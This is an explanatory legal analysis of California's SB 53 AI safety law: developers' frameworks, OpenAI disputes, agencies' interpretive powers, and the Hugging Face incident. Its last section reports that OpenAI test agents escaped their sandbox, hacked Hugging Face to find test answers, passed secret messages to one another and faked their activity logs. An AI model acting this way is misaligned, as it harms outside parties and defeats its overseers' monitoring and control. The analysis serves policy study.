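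*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored companies' frameworks on several aspects of risk management. For risk analysis and evaluation, the median score was 17% and the highest was only 39%.

### What the companies leave to their own judgment

A framework's definition of catastrophic risk can differ slightly from the statute's. OpenAI uses the broader term "systemic risk" because the same document serves as a public summary for the European Union's AI rules. Its examples of severe harm include "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses". SB 53 also counts serious injuries, so an attack that badly injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet SB 53's threshold but not OpenAI's. The omission probably makes no legal difference, since OpenAI also defines systemic risks as including every catastrophic risk under SB 53.

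Elsewhere OpenAI goes further than the statute by covering election interference and other large-scale manipulation, which SB 53's definition doesn't mention. If OpenAI broke a promise about manipulation, it could argue that the promise was never part of the framework the law requires. A developer could make the same argument about a promise covering smaller models.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. It was the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks, the four kinds of weapon named in SB 53 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), sabotage by AI and loss of control, and sets its own tiers of model capability for these risks. In a June 2026 legislative proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition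 of catastrophic risk "in line with" California's.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's general safety policy, relies on "Critical Capability Levels" that the company defines. According to ConductAtlas' summary of the policy, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, Google aims to inform the authorities if it "assesses" that a model at a critical level poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The clause depends on Google's own assessment, and the word "unmitigated" means that Google measures risk after safeguards for this purpose, a choice that the statutes leave open.

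That dependence affects what the Attorney General would have to prove. If a company promises a safeguard for any model that can hack a bank without human help, the Attorney General can use an expert witness to show that a model has that ability. If the company promises the safeguard for any model that it *determines* can hack a bank, it can answer that it never determined that. The Attorney General would then have to show that the company skipped its own process, or that the process was a sham.

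OpenAI's framework combines the two. Its tiers describe what a model can do, but the decision that a model has reached a threshold "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI could argue that it complies whenever it makes that judgment honestly, even if the judgment is wrong.

Descriptions of capabilities can be unclear too. A model can reach OpenAI's highest cyber tier by building exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. The same phrase appears in the company's older Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI pledged to halt development of a model at the "critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. After OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Johnston thought a plain reading put them at that level, but he conceded that the exploits might not have covered all levels of severity (Nolan,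 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*). OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had met the standard.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project first accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February 2026, days after the company released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires extra safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

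OpenAI answered that it needed these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

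A court deciding who was right would first have to choose between what OpenAI meant and what a reader would understand. A good argument for the reader's understanding is that the law makes developers publish frameworks so that outsiders can hold them to their commitments, which outsiders can't do if those commitments depend on unstated intentions. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was treating the model as high-risk in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project could argue that this means all the safeguards for that level, and OpenAI could answer that it meant only the ones against misuse by hackers.

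It would also matter whether the safety report clarified the framework or changed it. If OpenAI's reading was correct, the report only clarified it. But if the framework had required the safeguards for every model with high cyber risk, adding the autonomy condition was a material change, and OpenAI would have had to publish a modified framework with a justification within 30 days. A sentence in a safety report may not meet that requirement.

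Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to determine whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and its internal experts' judgment, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. There is some tension in how OpenAI treated uncertainty. It applied the high cyber rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but did not take the same precaution over autonomy.

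Finally, the case depends on whether the Preparedness Framework was legally binding. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as binding under California law, but in July called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. The difference may come from the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published on May 28. OpenAI would gain little by denying that the Preparedness Framework was binding for a February release. SB 53 had been in force since January 1, so unless OpenAI had published another framework, it would be admitting that it lacked one the law required.

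The question is harder for later releases. When OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework covers practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", which suggests that those practices are voluntary. But the Frontier Governance Framework also says that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI approves releases. The Attorney General could argue that OpenAI has made at least those details part of its legal framework.

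The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's next complaint, in September 2026, concerned the Frontier Governance Framework itself. It alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times, with the releases of GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI had not assigned any of these models a risk tier. Their system cards had no sections matching the framework's four risk categories, which are cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

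OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, the framework has no assessment for loss of control.

Both sides can find support in the Frontier Governance Framework:

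| Passage in OpenAI's framework | Who could use it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk | The Midas Project, because the sentence covers every category and has no exception |
| OpenAI documents the results of its risk assessments in a report that it equates with SB 53's transparency report | The Midas Project, because SB 53 requires developers to publish that report |
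| OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | OpenAI, because it can say that tiers were not practicable for some risks |
| The tiers for loss of control "remain exploratory", except for risks from AI self-improvement | OpenAI, because it can say that it never committed to final ratings |

The framework does not expressly commit OpenAI to publishing a tier for each model, so The Midas Project's case is stronger if it combines the framework with the statute. The transparency report due at each release must summarize the assessments conducted under the framework and their results. If OpenAI placed the models in tiers, those tiers look like results it should have summarized. Otherwise, it has to explain how it reviewed the tiers for each category before release. OpenAI's internal records would show whether it placed the models in tiers, and the Attorney General is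 better placed than a watchdog to obtain them.

The strength of the complaint varies across the four categories. For cyberattacks, the highest tier closely matches the "critical" level that OpenAI assigned to Astra, so little more than a label may be missing. For manipulation, the framework has no numbered tiers, and OpenAI writes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

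Loss of control is the most serious omission. The framework describes three tiers for it, and the statutory definition of catastrophic risk expressly covers a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. OpenAI could point to its testing for AI self-improvement under the Preparedness Framework, but a model might escape its developer's control without being able to improve itself. It could also point to its safeguards for Astra. OpenAI wrote in September that it had monitored the model's full activity, including its written reasoning, and required an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. These steps may well have reduced the risk, but they are not a published summary of how large OpenAI judged the risk to be.

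The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If a developer makes three releases and each counts as one violation, the maximum in California is $3 million. If each missing tier is a separate violation, and three categories have numbered tiers, the same releases make nine violations and the maximum is $9 million. New York has higher limits for repeat violations, so three similar releases after January 1, 2027 could bring penalties of up to $7 million ($1 million + $3 million + $3 million), even at one violation per release.

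### Does good faith excuse a breach?

Both laws exempt a developer's statement only if the developer made it "in good faith" and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". An honest but careless claim is therefore not exempt.

The exemption doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework. In SB 53, the exemption begins "This subdivision does not apply", and that subdivision contains only the ban on misleading statements. The duty to comply with the framework is in a different subdivision, and the penalty section lists a breach of that duty as a separate ground for a penalty. The New York State Senate arranged its bill the same way.

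Suppose a company's engineers honestly misread a clause and skip a safeguard, and the company then announces that it followed its framework. If the misreading was reasonable, the announcement is not a violation, but the company can still owe up to $1 million in California for skipping the safeguard. An unreasonable misreading may make the announcement a second violation, which would raise the maximum to $2 million.

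A developer might try to avoid this result by arguing that a framework is a set of statements about how the company manages risk, so a broken promise is only a statement that turned out to be false, and good faith excuses it. But the Attorney General doesn't have to allege a false statement, and only has to show what the framework required and that the company didn't do it.

Good faith could still help indirectly. Penalties depend on the "severity" of the violation, and neither law specifies whether severity means the danger created, the company's degree of fault, or both. A company that had asked outside lawyers about an unclear clause could argue that it deserves a smaller penalty than a company that ignored a clear rule.

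In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the ambiguity that OpenAI acknowledged would help it defend its public claim that it had complied, because it can be reasonable for a company to rely on one of two plausible readings of a clause. But a court would still have to choose a reading to decide whether OpenAI owed the safeguards. The exemption would help OpenAI even less with the missing risk tiers, because it covers only statements that a developer made, and the Midas Project's main complaint there is about information that OpenAI didn't publish.

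## Can any California agency say officially what SB 53's terms mean?

No California agency clearly has the power to issue a binding definition of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". SB 53 gives tasks to three state bodies, and each must interpret the law's terms to do its work. But the Attorney General can only argue for a reading in court or publish nonbinding opinions. The Office of Emergency Services can make regulations on one narrow subject, and the Department of Technology can advise the Legislature on three definitions, none of which is "catastrophic risk". California also forbids agencies to issue general rules informally, so they can't easily use guidance instead.

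### What each body can do under SB 53

Under section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code, only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties. Nothing in the act lets the Attorney General make regulations. The office's other duties mostly concern whistleblowers. Beginning on January 1, 2027, it must give the Legislature and the Governor an annual anonymized report on what whistleblowers have disclosed to it.

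The Office of Emergency Services is the only one of the three agencies that can make regulations under SB 53. Section 22757.13 requires it to run the reporting channels and review the incident reports that developers file. Subdivision (h) lets it adopt regulations only to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that developers may follow instead of California's incident-reporting rules. Any designated document must set reporting requirements that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

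For example, Congress might require developers to report the same four kinds of incident to a federal agency within ten days. The Office of Emergency Services could designate that law, and a developer could then declare that it intends to follow it. As long as the developer followed the federal law, California would treat it as meeting the state's reporting duties, even if it reported nothing to the state. But a breach of the federal standard would also violate SB 53. If Congress later extended the deadline to three months, the office would have to revoke its regulation. The office can also designate federal guidance, so guidance that is not binding under federal law could become binding on a developer that opted into it.

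This power doesn't extend to frameworks, transparency reports or summaries of internal-use risk, which the California Legislature put in a different section. But it does give the office one indirect way to interpret the law, because the office has to decide what California's rule requires before it can decide whether a federal rule is equivalent. Suppose the federal rule matches SB 53 except that developers have to report harm from a materialized catastrophic risk only if it kills or injures more than 50 people or costs over $1 billion. The two rules are equivalent if SB 53 has the same minimum, but if SB 53 covers any amount of harm, the federal rule is weaker and the office can't designate it. By designating it, the office would officially adopt the reading that SB 53 has that minimum, although only developers that opted in would have to follow the federal rule.

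The Department of Technology, which normally oversees the state's own IT projects, has a purely advisory role under Section 22757.14. It can make recommendations only on the three definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. It must consider whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would cover it, and whether outsiders could verify whether the law applies. If federal law adopts a definition, the department must align its recommendation with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

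The Legislature would then have to pass a bill. An ordinary California statute takes effect on January 1 of the year after its enactment, so if the department recommends a replacement for the 10^26 threshold on January 1, 2027, the replacement would normally apply from January 1, 2028 at the earliest. The department could also comment on "catastrophic risk", but SB 53 doesn't direct it to.

### The wider powers that lawmakers dropped

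SB 1047, the 2024 bill that preceded SB 53, would have created something closer to a regulator. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* analyzes an early version, which would have set up a Frontier Model Division within the Department of Technology to issue guidance and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. Later amendments placed the division under a new Board of Frontier Models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*.

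The text of California Legislature's *SB 1047* that emerged from these changes has no division, only a board of nine members. They would have included experts in weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, as well as people from the AI industry and the open-source community. The Government Operations Agency would have drafted three kinds of document each year, and none could take effect without the board's approval:

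- regulations updating the computing thresholds that determined which models the bill covered;
- regulations setting binding requirements for audits of developers;
- guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, including "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developers' main duties.

Even this board would have had no express power to redefine the bill's central term, "critical harm". But the guidance could have spelled out what developers had to do to prevent critical harm, and to write it, the agency would have had to address many of the kinds of questions that SB 53 leaves open.

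Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes passages of his veto message in which he objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. Those passages don't mention the board. He also wrote that "adaptability is critical" in regulating a technology this young. SB 53, which he signed a year later, is harder to adapt because only the Legislature can change its definitions.

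For a time, SB 53 included a small regulatory power. The July 2025 version would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027 onward, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The new definition could have included only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General found that other developers might also create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could only have sent the Legislature a proposal. The Attorney General could therefore have replaced the computing threshold but not the definition of "catastrophic risk."

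Amendments in September 2025 removed that power and gave the Department of Technology its advisory role instead. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told an Assembly hearing that the Attorney General "will no longer have the authority to issue regulations" (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said at the same hearing that the amendments came from negotiations with the Governor's administration and other interested parties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the change among several that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

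Yet some of those opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, also complained that the bill was vague. They objected to the "inherently subjective nature" of the terms that determine when a whistleblower is protected, and asked for a bright line. The amended bill did not set one or give any official the power to do so.

Wiener himself was unsure whether the bill's definitions covered chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves. He raised that example when a legislator asked what disasters the bill was meant to prevent, and said it "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill".

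Several legislative documents are misleading about the power that lawmakers dropped. The Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis of the final bill correctly says that the Department of Technology makes recommendations, but it also reprints an old statement from Wiener's office that SB 53 "authorizes the Attorney General to adjust the scoping of the bill". The Legislative Counsel's digests of the mid-2025 versions describe a power to update the definition of "foundation model" rather than "large developer". The July committee analysis is probably right, because it sets out the power and its limits in detail, and a supporters' letter in the Senate floor analysis matches it. Either way, the power concerned which companies or models the law covered.

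### Does a narrow power rule out a wider one?

Courts often assume that when a legislature grants one specific power, it means to withhold others of the same kind. That assumption fits SB 53 well. If the Office of Emergency Services could already make any regulation it found useful, it wouldn't need a separate power to designate federal standards. If an agency could redefine "frontier model" by regulation, the Department of Technology would have little reason to send recommendations to the Legislature. An earlier version of the bill also gave the Attorney General power to make regulations, and lawmakers removed it.

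Three arguments support an agency's power to clarify SB 53's terms. First, section 11342.2 of the Government Code recognizes that a statute's "express or implied terms" can authorize an agency to make regulations, so an agency may have an implied power to make the rules it needs to do a job the Legislature has given it. Second, SB 53 requires a liberal construction. Third, the power that lawmakers removed concerned coverage, so its removal is weaker evidence against a power to clarify "catastrophic risk", a power that no version of SB 53 expressly gave to anyone.

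These arguments might support some procedural rules. The Office of Emergency Services has to establish a "mechanism" for reporting incidents, and it could plausibly claim an implied power to decide how developers file a report or correct a mistake. A rule that a developer has nothing to report until more than 50 people are hurt would be harder to justify, because it would change who has to report and the office can run a reporting portal without it. The Attorney General has an even weaker claim to implied power, since a prosecutor doesn't need regulations to sue.

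An agency might look for a general power elsewhere in California law. The likeliest provisions don't go far enough:

- Section 11342.1 of the Government Code makes clear that the state's rules on how agencies adopt regulations don't themselves give agencies authority to adopt any. That authority has to come from another law.
- Section 11152 lets the head of a department make rules "to govern the activities of the department". A director could use it to organize staff, but the duties of AI companies aren't activities of the department.
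- Section 8567 lets the Governor issue orders and regulations to carry out the Emergency Services Act, the law under which the Office of Emergency Services does most of its work. SB 53's reporting rules are in a different code.
- The state constitution makes the Attorney General California's chief law officer, with a duty to see that its laws are uniformly and adequately enforced. That is a duty to enforce the laws, and it doesn't mention adding binding definitions to them.

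An agency that tried to define SB 53's terms by regulation would first need approval from the Office of Administrative Law, which reviews other agencies' proposed regulations and rejects those they have no authority to make. If the office approved the regulation, a developer could still challenge it in court. There is a strong case that no California agency has a general power to define SB 53's terms, though no court decision on SB 53 has settled the question.

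### The contrast with California's privacy law

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA) gave the Attorney General a general power to make regulations. Section 1798.185 of the Civil Code directed the Attorney General to adopt regulations "to further the purposes" of the act by July 1, 2020, and allowed additional ones as necessary. The original act also let any business ask the Attorney General for an opinion on how to comply. SB 53 has no equivalent of either provision.

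The power to make regulations affected how the CCPA was enforced. The CCPA let consumers tell a business to stop selling their personal information, but the 2018 text didn't mention browser settings that send this request automatically to every website a person visits. The Attorney General's 2020 regulations required businesses to honor these signals. In 2022 Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the cosmetics chain Sephora of ignoring them, among other violations, and Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. Sephora would have struggled to argue that the law didn't cover browser signals, because the regulations expressly did. Voters have moved the main power to make privacy regulations to a new agency, the California Privacy Protection Agency.

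A similar regulation under SB 53 could establish that deaths and serious injuries count together toward the 50-person threshold, or that a developer "discovers" an incident when its engineers find the relevant logs. Companies would then know the rule before an incident happened. Without such a regulation, they may learn the Attorney General's view only when the office sues one of them.

The CCPA is also evidence that the Attorney General cannot make regulations under every law the office enforces. If the office could, the Legislature would not have needed to give it the power to make regulations under the CCPA in 2018.

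### The ban on underground regulations

A California agency that can't make regulations can't issue the same rules as guidance instead. Section 11340.5 of the Government Code forbids state agencies to issue, use or enforce any guideline, bulletin, manual or other rule that amounts to a regulation, unless they have adopted it through the formal procedure. California lawyers call a rule that breaks this ban an **underground regulation**. Federal agencies often publish guidance instead of regulations, because federal law exempts interpretive rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments. California has no such general exemption.

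The ban is broad because section 11342.600 defines a regulation to include any standard of general application that an agency adopts to "implement, interpret, or make specific" the law it enforces or administers. A document that meets this definition is a regulation even if the agency calls it guidance.

Suppose the Office of Emergency Services posts a notice that developers must report any harm from a materialized catastrophic risk, however few the victims. The notice applies to every frontier developer and interprets a law that the office administers, so it is a regulation and the office would have to adopt it formally. But the office's express power to adopt regulations covers only the designation of federal standards, so it probably can't. An agency with general regulatory power can fix an underground regulation by formally adopting it afterward, but neither the Office of Emergency Services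 nor the Attorney General could do that.

Anyone can ask the Office of Administrative Law to determine whether a notice like this is an underground regulation, and an affected company can ask a court to declare it invalid. Winning wouldn't free the company from SB 53 itself. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court held that state labor officials' written policy on overtime pay for crews serving offshore oil platforms was void because the officials hadn't adopted it formally. But the court then interpreted the overtime rules itself and let the officials keep enforcing them. A court that struck down the notice could likewise decide that SB 53 requires reports of small harms after all.

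The ban applies to general rules, so agencies can still decide individual cases and advise individual companies. California's conclusion that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold could be lawful as a decision about one event, even if the state couldn't issue the same reading as a general rule.

Section 11340.9 of the Government Code contains further exceptions, and four of them could matter for SB 53:

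| Exception | Possible use under SB 53 | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Forms and instructions for using them | The incident form asks for deaths and serious injuries separately | The instructions can't contain a rule that the agency needs a regulation to make |
| Rules directed at a specifically named person or group | A letter tells one developer how the office understands "discovering" | The rule can't apply generally throughout the state |
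| The only legally tenable interpretation of a law | A notice explains that a fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage | It doesn't help where two readings are both defensible |
| Staff criteria for investigating, prosecuting or settling cases, if disclosure would help violators or the state's opponents | The Attorney General's lawyers keep a private list of the breaches they consider most serious | Developers can't learn the criteria |

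The exceptions are least useful when a term is ambiguous, which is when guidance would help most. An agency can safely publish an interpretation that nobody disputes, and it can keep some of its enforcement criteria secret. But if it publicly tells all developers which of two plausible readings it will apply, it risks issuing an underground regulation.

The ban on underground regulations is a problem for the popular proposal that officials settle ambiguous terms early. The Lawfare article *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) makes this proposal but doesn't discuss the ban. It recommends, for instance, that the Attorney General issue guidance on when the office would prosecute people under a law against pornographic deepfakes. Similar guidance on SB 53 would be safest if it explained the statute and gave examples that nobody could reasonably dispute. It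 would be most vulnerable to challenge if it set a numerical test that the statute doesn't contain, such as a minimum probability for a "material" risk.

In January 2025, Attorney General Bonta's office issued two legal advisories on how existing California laws apply to AI, one for businesses and consumers and one for health care. An advisory on SB 53 could similarly pull the relevant provisions together. Writing it might also require technical staff, and Curl reports that Bonta planned to hire some. The state's Department of Justice, which Bonta heads, estimated that carrying out SB 53 would take eight new positions and about $2 million a year, according to the Senate floor analysis. Part of that estimate was for reviewing incident reports, which go to the Office of Emergency Services under the final law.

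### Opinions, forms and lawsuits

The most formal interpretation available in California is probably a written opinion from the Attorney General. Section 12519 of the Government Code requires the Attorney General to answer legal questions from certain officials, including the Governor, members of the Legislature and district attorneys, if the questions relate to their offices. An AI company or a watchdog group can't request an opinion, but it can try to persuade a legislator to request one.

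Attorney General Rob Bonta has already interpreted the CCPA in an official opinion. Assemblymember Kevin Kiley asked whether consumers' right to see the personal information a business holds about them includes inferences the business has drawn, such as a guess that somebody is pregnant. Bonta answered in March 2022 that it generally does. The opinion's file number dates from 2020, so the answer took more than a year.

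A legislator could ask the Attorney General for an opinion on whether "more than 50 people" means deaths and serious injuries added together. That question suits an opinion because it depends only on the law. An opinion would be a poor way to settle whether a particular model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk," since the answer depends on disputed facts about the model. The Attorney General's office also generally declines questions already before a court, so a lawsuit over a term could rule out an opinion on it.

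An opinion doesn't bind courts or companies, although judges often give it weight. A developer might object that a general reading of SB 53 by the office that enforces it is an underground regulation, but this objection looks weak. Section 12519 specifically requires these opinions, and Bonta issued the one on inferences while his office was enforcing the CCPA.

The Office of Emergency Services can influence how developers read the law through its incident-reporting form. The statute lists four things the form must include but doesn't forbid other questions. If the form asked how many people were hurt and accepted any number, a developer's lawyers would take this as a hint that the office wants to hear about small incidents. If it rejected any number below 51, they would conclude that the office doesn't. Neither design would change the law, and a developer that relied on the form could still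 lose in court.

The office's annual report could also give hints. It must cover the "critical safety incidents" that the office has reviewed, so the office has to decide which events reported by developers and the public qualify. If it received 20 reports and counted three incidents, readers would know that it had rejected most of the reports. They might not learn why, because the office must anonymize and aggregate the information and leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise security.

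The Attorney General can state a detailed position in a lawsuit and write definitions into a settlement. A company might agree, for example, to report any incident in which its model injures even one person. If a judge approved the agreement, the company would have to follow that rule, while its competitors could keep using a narrower one. SB 1047 would have expressly let the Attorney General ask a court to declare what the law required. SB 53's enforcement section mentions only penalties, so a dispute about meaning is likely to reach a judge as part of a case accusing someone of breaking the law.

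### What the three bodies have published

In the months after SB 53 took effect, the state published very little about what the law's terms mean. In August 2026, the reporting page on the Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* site linked to a secure portal where developers and the public could file reports. The page contained restatements of some of the Legislature's findings and the rule on internal-use summaries, but no definitions or examples of its own and no mention of a federal standard that developers could follow instead.

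The California Department of Technology's online comment form had a field for each of the three definitions and another for optional input. The department planned information sessions on how to take part and warned that it might publish every response with the sender's name. As of August 2026, the department had not yet filed its first report, according to the state's tracker of legally required reports (under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

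The Attorney General has been more active, though mainly as an investigator and litigant. Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can help with interpretation because it may uncover how a company understood its own framework before anyone accused it of a breach.

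In November, Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he also alleged the company is a public nuisance. Public nuisance is a long-established legal claim against conduct that harms the community at large, and a court can decide it without ruling on what "catastrophic risk" means. Such claims remain available because SB 53 expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws. The Attorney General can therefore act against a dangerous AI developer without resolving SB 53's ambiguities, but winning on those grounds would not clarify what other developers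 have to report.

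## What did the Hugging Face attack show about how California reads SB 53?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first widely publicized test of SB 53's reporting rule. An official at the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack fell below the threshold for a report. The Attorney General later sued OpenAI over the attack under two older laws. Neither the official's statement nor the lawsuit settled any of the disputed terms in SB 53.

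### An escape during a hacking test

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. They escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems because they had reasoned that the company might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

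About 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. They also faked parts of their own activity logs. These details come from Mission Local's description of an investigation by the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI let the investigators in voluntarily but limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated the attack.

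Neither KQED nor Mission Local reports any deaths or injuries. When KQED published its article in July, it was unclear whether the agents had taken Hugging Face customers' data.

### What the Office of Emergency Services said

At a joint hearing of two Assembly committees on August 10, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the office's Homeland Security Division, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to require a report of "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

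Neither quotation identifies which part of the definition the attack failed to meet. The spokesperson's sentence is true, since the definition doesn't cover an ordinary data breach at an AI company, but that doesn't explain why this attack was not reportable.

Snow also made the remark at a hearing held for information only. The agenda, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), listed a combined 40 minutes for the Office of Emergency Services and the security company Palo Alto Networks. Snow's remark was not a regulation and does not bind the Attorney General, who could still sue OpenAI for failing to report the attack. A judge could also disagree with Snow.

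OpenAI could quote Snow in its defense, but it could hardly claim to have relied on what he said. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its role within days. If SB 53 did require a report within 15 days of discovery, the deadline had almost certainly passed before Snow spoke.

It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI told the office about the attack anyway. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but doesn't name them. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so OpenAI could have filed one without the public knowing.

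Others have nevertheless treated the state's answer as an account of what the law means. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organization GovAI, cites it as evidence of a gap in California's rules. Mission Local writes that SB 53 didn't cover several later incidents either, including ones at Anthropic and Meta, but doesn't attribute that conclusion to any official. A developer's lawyers could easily conclude the same about their client's next incident. The office has thus probably influenced how companies read the law, though it has published no rule that anyone could challenge.

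Some legislators were dissatisfied. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Governor Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But SB 53's process for recommending updates doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

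### Does the attack fit any of the four kinds of incident?

The answer is clear for two of the four kinds of critical safety incident and depends on interpretation for the others.

| Kind of incident | Facts of the attack | Did SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury | No |
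| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but with no reported death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | The agents harmed Hugging Face, but far less than the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds, as far as is known | No, if the harm must pass a threshold; possibly, if any harm is enough |
| A model's deception of its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents faked parts of their activity logs during a test of hacking skill | Possibly; it depends on the exception for evaluations and on whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

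The injury requirement greatly narrows what developers must report. In November the Attorney General wrote that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If loss of control alone required a report, OpenAI might have had to file more than 80 with California. Because someone must also be injured, it may not have had to file any under that heading. Outsiders can't be sure, since OpenAI has not published details of every case.

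**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents' conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk well, because they carried out a cyberattack without supervision from anyone at OpenAI and evaded its control. If any amount of harm is enough, the remaining question is whether there was a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage.

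Such a loss is at least imaginable. Many companies download models and other files from Hugging Face. If the agents had tampered with files that 20,000 companies then installed, and each had suffered $60,000 in damage, the total would have been $1.2 billion. OpenAI could answer that its agents were looking for test answers and had no reason to damage anything. That makes a huge loss less likely, but agents can also cause damage by accident.

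Snow's answer doesn't show how his office reads this part of the law. The office might think that a catastrophic risk has materialized only once harm passes one of the thresholds. Or it might accept that any harm is enough but think this attack was very unlikely to become a catastrophe. Both views fit his answer on Hugging Face, but they would lead to different answers for an attack that did little harm and could easily have killed hundreds.

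The **deception** category provides the best argument that OpenAI had to report the attack, because it requires no injury. SB 53's exception for evaluations applies only to this category, so a test that killed someone could still be reportable. Read literally, the exception doesn't cover the faked logs either, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking rather than deception. KQED's statement that SB 53 "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running" is therefore too broad, as is Mission Local's description of reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

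Even if the exception covers every adversarial safety test, it may not cover everything the agents did. They left the test environment and attacked a company that had no part in the test. The Attorney General could argue that from then on the agents were no longer acting in "the context of an evaluation". OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to pass the test the whole time.

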